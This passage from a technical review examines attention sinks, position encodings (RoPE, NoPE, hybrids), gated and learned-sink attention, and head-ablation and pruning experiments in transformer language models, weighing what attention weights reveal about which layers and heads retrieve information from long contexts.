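| RoPE | 0.0175 | 0.0112 | 0.00014 | 85.9% |
| NoPE | 0.0157 | 0.0114 | 0.00014 | 80.2% |
| Learned positions | 0.0201 | 0.0105 | 0.00015 | 91.3% |

Within this study, needle mass and accuracy rank the versions in the same order. But RoPE and NoPE rank in the opposite order from Yang and colleagues' comparison, and NoPE doesn't even show a weaker preference for the question at the end. The most likely reason is that Yang and colleagues trained their NoPE model from scratch, whereas this one was first trained with RoPE, which was then removed. This study's test texts were also much shorter, at about 4,000 tokens. Either way, NoPE attention doesn't inherently focus more on the needle.

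The hybrids in *RePo* fit better with earlier results because, as in Liu and colleagues' models, a minority of NoPE layers works best. A model with two RoPE layers for every NoPE layer reached 90.5 percent on the needle tests, compared with 88.3 percent for the opposite ratio. On LongBench, a set of more realistic tasks with texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the mostly RoPE hybrid scored 23.0 and the mostly NoPE hybrid 11.3, while pure RoPE scored 20.9 and pure NoPE 7.0.

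*RePo* finds that the model's learned positions rise or fall steadily, as in RoPE, in only 4 percent of 16-token stretches. In 22 percent they are nearly constant, which amounts to NoPE, and the rest mix the two patterns. A clean split between ordered and unordered attention may therefore result from forcing each layer to use one or the other. The lower third of the model kept ordinary RoPE throughout. Reversing this arrangement, with learned positions at the bottom and RoPE above, made training unstable, perhaps because the lower layers depend more on plain word order.

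### NoPE layers that learn about distance

In a hybrid model, a NoPE layer's attention can depend on distance as well as content, even though its scores contain no term for distance. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (September 2026) shows that the local layers leave traces of distance in the residual stream and that the NoPE layers learn to use them.

The argument starts with a sliding-window layer that splits its attention evenly over the last $w$ tokens. If the token values are unrelated to each other, two outputs resemble one another only to the extent that their windows overlap. For two positions $d$ tokens apart, the expected cosine similarity is

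$$c(d) \approx \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{d}{w}\right)$$

With a window of 64, the averages at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 terms, those at positions 32 apart share half, and those at positions more than 64 apart share none. Nearby tokens therefore end up with similar vectors, however long the text is. With full attention over a long text, the averages at positions 990 and 1,000 share 99 percent of their terms, so similarity hardly distinguishes a distance of ten tokens from a distance of one.

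The next NoPE layer compares these vectors. Its average score at distance $d$ is

$$\ell(d) = \mathbb{E}\left[x_i^\top M\, x_{i-d}\right]$$

where $x$ is the vector that enters the layer and $M$ combines the query and key matrices. If training shapes $M$ so that similar vectors score highly, recent tokens get higher scores even though the layer has no position encoding.

The researchers tested this in models of 120 and 350 million parameters that alternate sliding-window and NoPE layers. Before training, nearby tokens already had similar vectors, as the argument predicts, and the NoPE scores were almost flat. A preference for recent tokens appeared early in training and persisted at every depth. Replacing the sliding windows with Kimi's version of linear attention gave the same pattern.

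Language could also produce this pattern, because neighbouring words tend to concern the same subject. To check, the researchers fed the models random tokens. Nearby vectors were still similar, so the architecture contributes to the pattern. However, this similarity carried over to the NoPE scores less consistently.

Smaller windows strengthened the similarity and also lowered prediction error. When the researchers removed RoPE from the sliding-window layers too, models with large windows failed to learn language properly. They suspect these models had no adequate signal of distance left. They concede that the comparison between window sizes doesn't isolate the effect of recency.

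This can be consistent with the 0.029 share of attention that Yang and colleagues' NoPE layers put on the end of a 32,000-token text, because a small share can still be disproportionate. If the question and answer had 50 tokens, an even split would give them 0.0016, and 0.029 would be about eighteen times that. The scores can be higher for these tokens while most of the attention goes elsewhere, because a long text has so many other tokens.

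In a NoPE layer, the distance term $r$ in the previous section's three-part score is zero, but the content match $m$ now includes some information about distance. This matters most for text within or near the reach of the local layers. It doesn't help the layer attend to a needle 16,000 tokens back, so attention to that needle is still good evidence that the layer is matching content.

### Changing the local layers without retraining

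If the rest of the training recipe stays the same, a training comparison can show that an encoding causes attention to gather in certain layers, but not that this attention causes the better scores, because retraining changes every weight in the model. One result from Liu and colleagues avoids this problem. They trained a 776-million-parameter hybrid, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every NoPE layer, on 4,096-token texts, then changed how it runs on longer texts without training it further.

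One change limits the linear layers to a window of 4,096 tokens. The other multiplies the NoPE layers' scores by $\ln n / \ln 4096$ for a text of $n$ tokens, to offset the softmax's tendency to spread attention more thinly over longer texts. At 65,536 tokens, the factor is 1.33. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on one of RULER's single-needle tests.

| Change to the trained model | 4k | 16k | 64k |
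|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2 | 0 |
| Scale the NoPE scores | 99 | 9 | 0 |
| Limit the linear layers | 99 | 96 | 53 |
| Both | 99 | 99 | 90 |

At 16,000 tokens, limiting the linear layers raised accuracy from 2 to 96 percent without changing any weights in the NoPE layers. The NoPE layers could evidently already retrieve at this length, but they needed usable input from the layers around them. This supports Yang and colleagues' explanation of their window much better than their own comparison does, because fine-tuning could also have changed the NoPE layers in that comparison. It also means we can't credit retrieval to the NoPE layers alone.

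The local layers also matter during further training. Liu and colleagues continued training their sliding-window hybrids on 32,000-token texts. Although the windowed layers could attend to only 128 tokens, their query and key matrices changed much more than those of the NoPE layers. Widening the window to 2,048 tokens for this stage improved results on RULER and on BABILong, which tests whether a model can track facts scattered through a long text.

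Even a layer with a window of 2,048 can't attend to a fact 20,000 tokens back, so the wider window must have helped indirectly, either by preparing better queries and keys for the NoPE layers or by passing information forward over several layers. The windowed layers' needle mass is exactly zero at both widths for a needle at that distance, so this measure would not detect their contribution.

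## Training comparisons that remove the sink or change the task

A softmax head with no relevant information to retrieve usually puts its weight on a sink, whatever its position encoding. Some newer models give heads another way to contribute nothing, and in several of them the first token gets far less attention. Comparing these models with ordinary ones shows how much can be inferred about a layer's work from a small sink.

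### A gate on each head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared some 30 variants of attention in models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Their 15-billion-parameter baseline is the model whose first token gets 46.7 percent of attention on average. In the most successful variant, a head first computes its attention weights and its output $o_i$ in the ordinary way. A learned matrix $W_g$ then turns the current token's vector $x_i$ into a list of numbers, one for each coordinate of the output. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range between 0 and 1, and the head multiplies its output by the results, coordinate by coordinate:

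$$o'_i = o_i \odot \sigma(x_i W_g)$$

When the gate values are near 0, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, wherever its attention went.

A sink can have exactly the same effect. Suppose the first token's value vector is zero and the token gets a share $s$ of a head's attention. If $\tilde a_{ij}$ are the weights on the other tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, the output of this head and that of a gated head without a sink are

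$$o_i = (1-s)\sum_{j \ge 2} \tilde a_{ij} v_j, \qquad o'_i = g\sum_{j \ge 2} \tilde a_{ij} v_j$$

where $g$ is a single gate value for the whole head. The two are equal when $g = 1-s$. A head with 90 percent of its attention on the sink therefore does the same thing as a head with no sink and a gate at 0.1. Their first-token shares are 0.9 and 0.

Measurements by Qiu and colleagues suggest that, in practice, gated heads spread their attention over the text and the gate then removes most of their output. In the gated model, the values in the attention output have an average size of 0.71 before the gate and 0.05 after it, which is close to the average in the ungated baseline.

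Qiu and colleagues say the gate filters out context that is irrelevant to the current token, but its ability to do this is limited because it acts after the head has added the tokens' values together. A gate with one value per head scales every token's contribution by the same factor, so it can't keep a relevant token while dropping the irrelevant ones around it. If the gate has one value per coordinate, it can separate two tokens only if their values lie in different coordinates.

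Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, measured how selective the gate is in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. They divided the attention output into patterns across the tokens of a text and compared those closely aligned with the attention that goes to sinks with the rest. The gate kept 4.7 percent of the energy (squared size) of the sink-aligned patterns and 4.4 percent of the energy of the others. After they standardised each coordinate, which removes scaling common to all tokens, the sink-aligned patterns kept 74 percent of their strength and the others 94.5 percent. The gate weakens the sink-aligned patterns more than the others, but most of its effect is a general reduction.

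### Why the sink disappears

Qiu and colleagues trained several altered gates, and the results help to rule out explanations for the sink's removal other than the gate letting heads output almost nothing. The table gives the average gate value, the first token's share of attention, the largest number in the residual stream (averaged over layers) and perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Version | Gate value | First-token share | Largest activation | Perplexity |
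|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | – | 0.467 | 1053 | 6.026 |
| One gate value per coordinate | 0.116 | 0.048 | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate value per head | 0.172 | 0.073 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Gate shared by all heads | 0.271 | 0.301 | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 0.221 | 0.297 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 0.335 | 0.364 | 471 | 5.917 |
| Gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 0.451 | 892 | 5.900 |

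A head needs its own gate, one that responds to the current token and can close, to turn off only when its output isn't needed. Each of the last four versions lacks one of these features. A shared gate can't turn off one head and leave another on. A gate on the value vectors acts on the tokens that a head attends to, so it can't turn the head off for one reading position and leave it on for the next. In all four versions, the first token keeps at least 29 percent of attention. The last row is the strongest evidence, because its gate has the same form as the successful one except that its value can't fall below one half, and the sink is nearly as large as in the baseline.

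Even the best version still concentrates some attention on the first token. If the test texts were 4,096 tokens long, like the training texts, an even split would give that token about 0.002 of the attention on average, and 0.048 is more than twenty times that.

A model can have large sinks without the extreme activations that usually accompany them. The gate on the value vectors reduces the largest activation from 1053 to 125, but the first token still receives 29.7 percent of attention. Qiu and colleagues say that this gate and the shared one don't reduce attention to the first token, but in their table it falls by about a third.

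Improvements in prediction don't closely track reductions in the sink. The gate whose value can't fall below one half achieves nearly half of the best version's improvement in perplexity, but leaves the sink almost intact. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the non-linearity that a gate adds. A head's value and output matrices, applied one after the other, amount to a single linear map, and a non-linear step between them lets the head compute more. Reduced attention to the first token therefore can't explain all of a gated model's higher scores.

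### Long texts without a sink

If the sink took attention that a model needed for retrieval, removing it should improve long-context scores. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training a gated and an ungated model on 3.5 trillion tokens, then on another 80 billion tokens in texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, using YaRN, which adjusts RoPE's rotation for longer texts. The table gives their scores on RULER.

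| Test length | Ungated | Gated | Ungated, with YaRN | Gated, with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 16k | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32k | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64k | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128k | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

The two models perform almost equally well at 32,000 tokens, which is within their training range. A large sink evidently reduces retrieval very little at that length, as we would expect from the softmax arithmetic.

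The two models differ mainly in how well they tolerate YaRN's change to RoPE, so the gated model's 27-point lead at 128,000 tokens is weak evidence that sinks hurt at greater lengths. After the change, the gated model also leads by 35 points at 32,000 tokens, where the two models had performed equally well before. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relies on its sink to regulate how much attention the text gets, and that the sink can't adapt to altered rotations without training, whereas a gate doesn't depend on attention scores. They concede that they have no rigorous theory of this.

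### A sink that belongs to no token

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models give each head a different way to do nothing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax, which allows it to pay no attention to any token. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled score and $c$ the learned number, the weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{c} + \sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

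*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Evan Miller's 2023 proposal to add a constant to the softmax denominator, and Su and colleagues report that MiMo-V2-Flash also uses a learned version. *Heads of Security* (2026) explains that GPT-OSS treats $c$ as the score of one extra entry in the softmax, then discards that entry's weight. The remaining weights, which are all on real tokens, aren't rescaled, so they sum to less than 1.

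Subtracting the same amount from every token's score has no effect in an ordinary softmax, but here it moves weight from the text to the sink. A head can therefore contribute almost nothing by giving every token a low score.

The invented scores from the start of this report, where the first token had a score of 3 and acted as a sink, illustrate the effect on measurements. Suppose a learned sink with $c = 3$ replaces the first token as the sink, and the first token's score drops to 0.

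| | First token as sink | Learned sink, raw weights | Learned sink, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned sink | – | 0.62 | excluded |
| Token 1 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Token 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Token 3 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Token 4 (current) | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The first token's share drops from 0.64 to 0.03 between the first two columns, but tokens 2 to 4 get nearly the same weights in both. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the two heads therefore produce almost the same output. Rescaling the visible weights to sum to 1 would also make the second head appear to have acquired a strong recency bias.

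The first token keeps some of its role even when a model has a learned sink. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, still found first-token sinks in GPT-OSS, mainly in the middle layers. They suggest this is because the learned sink has no value vector, so attention to it adds nothing to the output, while attention to the first token can add a small fixed vector. They didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the learned sink replaces the first token as the way for a head to add nothing, and the attention that still goes to the first token has a different purpose.

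The first-token sinks in GPT-OSS also strengthen and weaken from layer to layer, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues attribute to the model alternating between full attention and 128-token windows. In a windowed layer, only the first 128 positions of a 1,000-token text can attend to the first token. Even if they all put their full attention weight on it, its average share across the text would be about 0.13, below the 0.3 cut-off that Gu and colleagues use to count sinks. The heads in such a layer may still put most of their weight on the learned sink.

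### Correcting for the other ways to do nothing

A fairer comparison counts everything that keeps a head from passing on text. Assume, as before, that the first token contributes nothing, and let $g_i$ be the head's gate value, which is 1 if there is no gate. The idle share is then

$$u_i = 1 - g_i \sum_{2 \le j \le i} a_{ij}$$

In an ordinary head, this is the first token's share. With a learned sink, we add the sink's share, which gives 0.66 in the example, close to the original head's 0.64. For the model with one gate value per head, the averages that Qiu and colleagues report give roughly 1 − 0.172 × 0.927, or 0.84, compared with 0.47 for the ungated model. The gated heads would seem idle only 7 percent of the time if we looked at the first token's share alone.

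The calculation shows that a low first-token share is not evidence that a layer uses the content of the text. The 0.84 doesn't show that the gated model uses less of the text, because its value vectors may be longer, which would make up for the low gate, and the average of a product can differ from the product of two averages. Attention to the needle also has to be multiplied by the gate. A gated head that puts 80 percent of its attention on the needle passes on only 1.6 percent of the needle's value if its gate is at 0.02.

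Averaging attention across layers is harder in hybrids, because linear-attention layers have no softmax weights and researchers usually leave them out. Rizwan and colleagues measured a small hybrid in which two of eight layers use softmax, and those two gave the first token 18.3 percent of their attention. Counting the other six as zero would reduce the figure to 4.6 percent. The same choice arises for Kimi K3, where 24 of 93 layers use softmax. Rizwan and colleagues recommend reporting each layer's value and the number of layers in the average.

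### The same architecture with another objective

Rizwan and colleagues trained four models of about one million parameters each that differ only in how they combine tokens and layers. The first uses ordinary softmax attention with RoPE, and the second adds a gate like the one Qiu and colleagues tested. The third is the hybrid, with three simplified linear-attention layers for every gated softmax layer. The fourth adds attention residuals to the hybrid, so that each layer takes a weighted average of earlier blocks' outputs instead of their running sum. The models read sequences of 96 symbols containing four key-value pairs and had to return the value paired with a given key.

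The clearest result came from the ordinary softmax model. It normally learned both to answer the question and to predict the next symbol at every position. Rizwan and colleagues trained it again with only the answer counting towards the loss.

| Training objective | First-token share, mean of three runs | Individual runs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every position and the answer | 0.316 | 0.455, 0.089, 0.405 | 32.0% |
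| The answer only | 0.049 | 0.051, 0.046, 0.050 | 33.3% |

An even split of attention would give the first token an average of 0.044 at this length, so the models trained only on the answer have essentially no sink. This fits the idea that sinks form when a head must produce an output at many positions where it has nothing useful to attend to. A trial with different padding also fits this idea. The first token got 9.5 percent of attention when the experimenters replaced 15 percent of a repeating pattern with random symbols, and 43.8 percent when they replaced half. Each figure comes from a single run.

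Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective produces the sink, "not the architecture". Their experiment supports a role for the objective, but it can't rule out a role for the architecture, which they kept fixed. Qiu and colleagues kept the objective and changed the architecture, and the sink nearly vanished. A sink seems to need both a softmax that forces heads to attend somewhere and an objective that often gives them nothing to attend to.

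The gate had no clear effect in the small models. It lowered the average first-token share from 0.316 to 0.261, but runs of the same model differed by much more than that. Three runs that differed only in their random starting point gave 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405, so comparing one run of each design could have shown either an increase or a decrease.

This isn't a failed replication, because the small models' gates stayed mostly open, averaging 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the large model. Qiu and colleagues also tested a gate that couldn't close, which averaged 0.653 and left the sink nearly intact. The small models had trained on only about 2.3 million symbols, compared with 400 billion tokens for the large ones. Evidently, adding a gate doesn't remove the sink unless the model also learns to close it.

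Rizwan and colleagues also report that sinks, extreme activations and position bias moved independently. The evidence is good that activations moved independently of the sink. The gate cut the largest activation from 74.9 to 36.2 with no clear change in the sink. Attention residuals cut it from 97.9 to 38.9, while the first-token share rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. Part of the second reduction is automatic, since a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

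The evidence on position bias is weaker. At 768 symbols, eight times the training length, the recency gap was 15.2 points for the ordinary model and 0.2 for the gated model. Yet the paper's discussion calls the gated model's bias stronger, because its accuracy rose from about 22 percent in the first tenth of the text to 50 percent in the last. At the training length, the ordinary and gated models favoured the start by 10.9 and 15.9 points, but the spread between runs was 16.5 and 13.4 points.

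The models were also poor at the task. Picking a value from the text at random would score 25 percent, not far below the softmax models, and the hybrids scored below blind guessing. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the hybrids' failure to their simplified linear layers, which lack a step that removes outdated content. Results from models this weak can't establish how attention to the first token relates to the recency gap.

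### Position bias from the demands of the task

*Lost in the Middle* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) provides better evidence on position bias, using two tests from research on human memory. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. In free recall, the model must repeat the whole list in any order, so every item matters equally. In running span, it must repeat only the last $n$ items, where $n$ varies from 1 to 7, so the last item is always needed but the seventh from the end is needed only when $n$ is 7.

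Models trained on running span recalled an item better the closer it was to the end of the list. The task rewarded this, which is enough to explain it. Models trained on free recall recalled nearly everything, but they tended to start with the first items and continue in order, though nothing in the task favoured the start. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled both ends of the list better than the middle. The Llama model trained on both still recalled nearly every item, but started its answers from either end.

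The Llama result shows that a model can have the same accuracy at every position, and so a recency gap of about zero, while still treating the beginning and end differently. Attention weights don't predict the gap either. Salvatore and colleagues found sinks in the models trained on each of the tasks, including running span, where accuracy favoured the end. A model can therefore have a sink on the first token and still remember the latest tokens better.

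Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model on free recall to find out why it favours the start of the list. A recurrent network, which processes the list one item at a time, also began its recall with the first items. T5, whose encoder reads the list in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list. They conclude that the preference for the start requires both a uniform demand on memory and processing in one direction. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction. The recurrent network's result also suggests that a model can favour early items without a transformer's attention sink.

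However, they think sinks do contribute within the transformers. They applied dropout, which randomly sets values to zero, to the whole of each attention layer whose average weight on the first token was above 0.8. Free recall got worse across the list, most of all at the first item, but running span did not change significantly. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their advantage at both ends of the list.

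Dropout affected the whole layer, so the damage might have come from disrupting attention other than the sink. Salvatore and colleagues report that, in a further check, disrupting attention at the first token impaired recall of the whole list, while disrupting it at other positions impaired recall only nearby. This makes a role for the sink more likely. In either case, the models needed these layers to recall the whole list, even though their large share of attention on the first token would have suggested they were mostly idle.

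## Experiments that disable or disturb parts of a trained model

In their dropout test, Salvatore and colleagues changed one part of a trained model and ran it again. Such experiments can test what attention weights seem to show. If a head with a large sink is idle, removing it should not hurt the model's performance. If the heads that attend to a needle retrieve it, the model should miss the needle without them. Disabling heads that attend only to nearby tokens should impair retrieval of a distant fact less than disabling the retrieval heads.

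The most common intervention is ablation, which means setting a head's output to zero. Experimenters can also remove tokens from the model's memory, add random noise to a head, or replace some of its weights with older ones.

### Removing tokens from memory

As a model generates text, it stores the key and value of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. This key-value cache grows with the text. The collapse that Xiao and colleagues observed in 2023 happened because the cache kept only the most recent tokens. Permanently keeping the first four tokens as well prevented the collapse.

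The softmax explains why removing a few tokens can have such a large effect. Suppose a head gives the first token a share $s$ of its attention and that token's value vector is close to zero. Without the first token, the other weights must sum to 1, so each is multiplied by $1/(1-s)$. If $s$ is 0.9, the head's output becomes about ten times as large, and the same happens in many other heads at once. We would therefore expect the collapse even if the first token held no useful information and heads attended to it only to keep their output small.

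*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* argues that a model may rely on its sink token, the opening marker, even if many of the heads that attend strongly to it are expendable.

The collapse is consistent with Peng and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B still had a sink when they left the opening marker out of its input. In their experiment, the model processed the text from the beginning, and whichever token came first became the sink. In a capped cache, the model computed the surviving keys and values while the original first token was still present, so none of the surviving tokens acquired the features of a sink.

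Keeping four tokens restores fluent prediction, but the model still can't retrieve facts from tokens it has dropped. Oskin measured this loss on RULER. Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.9 with full attention over 128,000 tokens and 14.8 with only a window of recent text. When Oskin added earlier sentences that contained rare words from the question, for a total of about 25,000 stored tokens, the score rose to 70.8. The method did less well on Mistral-7B at 32,000 tokens, scoring 67.8 compared with 75.5 for full attention. Both models depend on distant text, but Llama needed only a small part of it, so much of the attention it normally gives to the rest probably contributes little to its answers.

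Oskin also tested what attention to the sink does inside individual heads of Mistral-7B. One change set a head's whole output to zero. The other took the attention that the head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. If the sink's value is close to zero, the second change turns the head's output $o_i$ into

$$o'_i = o_i + \frac{s}{64}\sum_{j=i-63}^{i} v_j$$

The head keeps everything it had gathered from the text and adds a blurred average of recent tokens. In layers 0 and 8, adding this average did more harm than removing the head's output entirely. This fits the interpretation of the sink as a null position and shows that putting surplus attention weight on recent tokens can do harm. Some of the harm may have occurred because later layers had never received such an average in training, regardless of its content.

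### Removing heads that attend to the sink

If a head does nothing when it attends to the sink, removing it should be harmless on texts where it attends there. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) tested this on heads in Llama-2-7B, including the one that is active on computer code but attends mainly to the first token on Wikipedia text. Setting that head's output to zero did not change the prediction error on Wikipedia text, so in this case the attention pattern correctly indicated when the head was idle.

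*Garbage Attention* tested the idea on every head in three models by removing one head at a time and measuring accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Removing a head with a large sink made almost no difference, but removing one with a small sink also lowered accuracy only occasionally. The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single head rarely matters in a model with about a thousand of them.

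Removing many heads together is a harder test. The paper ranks heads by the average weight they give to the opening marker and removes those with the highest averages, except in the first and last layers. The table gives scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, before and after removing 12.5 percent of the heads.

| Test | Gemma-3-4B, intact | Gemma-3-4B, pruned | Qwen3-4B, intact | Qwen3-4B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
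| MMLU | 59.7 | 59.4 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 75.0 | 54.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39.2 | 26.3 | 86.1 | 31.7 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 7.1 | 4.8 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| GovReport (summarising long reports) | 27.0 | 14.0 | 30.0 | 23.5 |

The removed heads look idle on MMLU, but without them Qwen lost nearly two thirds of its mathematics score. The paper measured the sinks on MMLU questions, just as the model started its answer. Heads that are idle then may be active when a model writes out a calculation. Slight damage could also add up over a long answer. If each of 100 tokens had a 1 percent chance of a fatal error, the model would get only 37 percent of the answers it would otherwise get right, which is about the share of its mathematics score that Qwen kept.

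The last two rows are the most relevant to long contexts, and both models' scores fell on both tests. However, the experiments used at most 4,096 tokens, and even the intact models scored poorly on HotpotQA, so the results provide little evidence about retrieval over long distances.

Sinks still identify expendable heads better than some alternatives do. In the paper, choosing which heads to disable by the size of their weights cut Qwen's mathematics score to 1.7, and choosing them by both weights and inputs left it at 18.8.

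Large sinks are concentrated in the deeper layers, which other researchers have often found easier to remove, so the effects of sink size and depth are hard to tell apart. The paper's tests on whole layers help to separate them. Removing a quarter of Gemma-3-12B's layers by sink size left an average score of 54.7 on eight multiple-choice tests, compared with 46.6 for removing layers from the top down. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top-down order did better, with 42.6 compared with 39.0. These tests also removed each layer's feed-forward network, so they don't isolate the effect of attention.

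A more direct sign of an idle head is a small output. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve ways of identifying idle heads in 14 models. One was the average weight on the first token. Another was the average length of a head's output relative to that of the other heads in its layer:

$$r^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{\bar o^{(\ell,h)}}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \bar o^{(\ell,k)}}, \qquad \bar o^{(\ell,h)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|o_i^{(\ell,h)}\big\|$$

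A value of 0.1 means the head's output is a tenth as long as the average for its layer. Unlike in the pruning experiments, the researchers chose which heads to disable separately for each input, which is a fairer test of whether a head is idle on a particular text. They then counted how many heads they could disable while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1 percent of the original.

| Model | Chosen by weight on the first token | Chosen by the best other measure |
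|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The comparison favours the right-hand column because it takes the best of eleven measures for each model. But relative output length alone was the best measure in eight of the 14 models and among the best three in 13. The two approaches also select mostly different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, when each measure flagged about a tenth of the heads, weight on the first token picked out fewer than a fifth of the heads flagged by any measure based on entropy, values or outputs.

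In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, comparing sinks across layers could lead to opposite conclusions about which part of the model is idle, depending on the test. To flag 15 percent of heads, the researchers had to set the cut-off for the first token's weight at 0.08 on MMLU and 0.27 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. On MMLU, the flagged heads were mostly in later layers and included more than 60 percent of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, many were in early layers, including more than half of the heads in layer 3. Flagging heads by relative output length instead gave almost the same cut-offs on both tests, 0.46 and 0.44, and almost the same distribution across layers.

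Results from other kinds of model also suggest that a head with a large sink isn't necessarily useless. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed heads one by one from models that process sound and video as well as text. Removing heads with similar sinks changed performance in opposite directions, and the paper infers that the sink's value carries useful information. However, the change it lists for a head with a sink of 0.70 is only 0.7 percent, so part of the difference between heads could be chance.

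*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) studied heads fixed on the opening marker in models that use ALiBi's decay mask. Removing these heads barely affected performance. But when the researchers reset the heads' weights and trained them briefly, the heads began to attend to the text, so the paper calls them dormant rather than redundant. "Dormant" here describes what the heads could learn to do, and they may still have been doing almost nothing before the reset.

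### Removing heads that attend to the needle

There is stronger evidence that heads retrieve what they attend to. DuoAttention labels a head by how much the model's output changes when that head can no longer attend to distant tokens, so its labels reflect how much the model depends on the head's attention as well as where the head attends. In the hybrids that Liu and colleagues trained, these labels agreed with the hit rates. But on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were so concentrated near zero that the researchers put everything above 0.001 in the "high" group. A retrieval head by this standard may depend only slightly on distant tokens.

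Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, selected heads by their attention and then disabled them. They worked with models that read text and images together, where the needle can be a picture. Wu and colleagues' method of finding retrieval heads by the tokens they copy wouldn't work here, because a picture contains no words to copy. Li and colleagues instead measured the attention mass $M$ that flows from the question to the needle, and subtracted the mass for a meaningless question:

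$$S_h = M_{\text{needle}}(\text{question}) - M_{\text{needle}}(\text{``N/A''})$$

The subtraction removes attention that the needle would get regardless of the question, such as attention due to its position or to how much it stands out from its surroundings. The remaining attention is much better evidence of matching by content than the raw attention mass is.

A follow-up experiment set all attention weights to zero in the top 5 percent of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, 58 in total. The model failed at finding both text and images at every length and depth tested. Disabling 58 random heads did far less harm, as did disabling random heads from the same layers.

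The researchers also tested the model on questions about long documents and slides, with contexts of 128,000 tokens. This time they disabled every head that had ranked in the top 5 percent on any of four needle tests.

| Heads disabled | Long documents (MMLongBench-Doc) | Slides (SlideVQA) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 71.2% |
| Random heads | 32.2% | 52.6% |
| Retrieval heads | 5.7% | 8.9% |

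Disabling random heads lowered the model's scores by 16 and 19 points, so some of the drop in the last row would probably result from disabling any large group of heads. But disabling the retrieval heads lowered the scores by 43 and 62 points, which confirms that these heads' attention to the evidence mattered.

A further test blocked the selected heads' attention from the question and answer to the evidence, but left the rest of their computation intact. Retrieval still got much worse. This addresses the objection that the heads might matter for some other reason, because the test removed only the connection that the attention weights had identified.

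Retrieval also begins before the model writes its answer. Disabling the heads only while the model was writing did much less harm than disabling them from the start, when it was still processing the context and question. Oskin found something similar in text-only models. When several passages of the same form compete, the model uses the one that is present when it processes the key word of the question. If the experimenter adds the right passage later, the model doesn't use it until it has processed the question again. A method that examines attention only while the model writes, as Wu and colleagues' copying score does, may therefore miss heads that help with retrieval earlier.

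The selected heads changed with the length of the context. Averaged over six models, the sets found at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens shared 71 percent of their heads for text and 60 percent for images. In Qwen3-VL-32B, the average layer was 33 for image heads found only at the shorter length and 52 for those found only at the longer length. So a layer can look like a retrieval layer at one length and not at another.

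Despite these differences, each set mattered at both lengths. Disabling the heads found at 8,000 tokens left Qwen3-VL-8B with an accuracy of 9.1 percent for text and zero for images on contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. Disabling those found at 128,000 tokens reduced both scores to zero on contexts of 8,000 to 35,000 tokens. This may be because the two sets share most of their heads. Li and colleagues didn't isolate the heads specific to one length in this test.

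The same heads do more than find distant facts. Disabling them lowered accuracy on four tests of reasoning about images, which don't hide evidence in a long context, by an average of 24 points when the model answered directly and 39 points when it reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning requires the model to use the evidence repeatedly. They add that a longer answer gives the damaged model more chances to make mistakes.

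Oskin studied retrieval by moving a passage instead of disabling a head. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still found a distant passage when its stored keys were presented at any position within the trained range, so their attention must rely on a match with the passage's content. That match depends heavily on shared words. When the question described the passage without using any of its words, success fell from 95 percent for passages near the question to between 0 and 16 percent at distances of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, in every model tested.

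### Restoring the weights that direct attention

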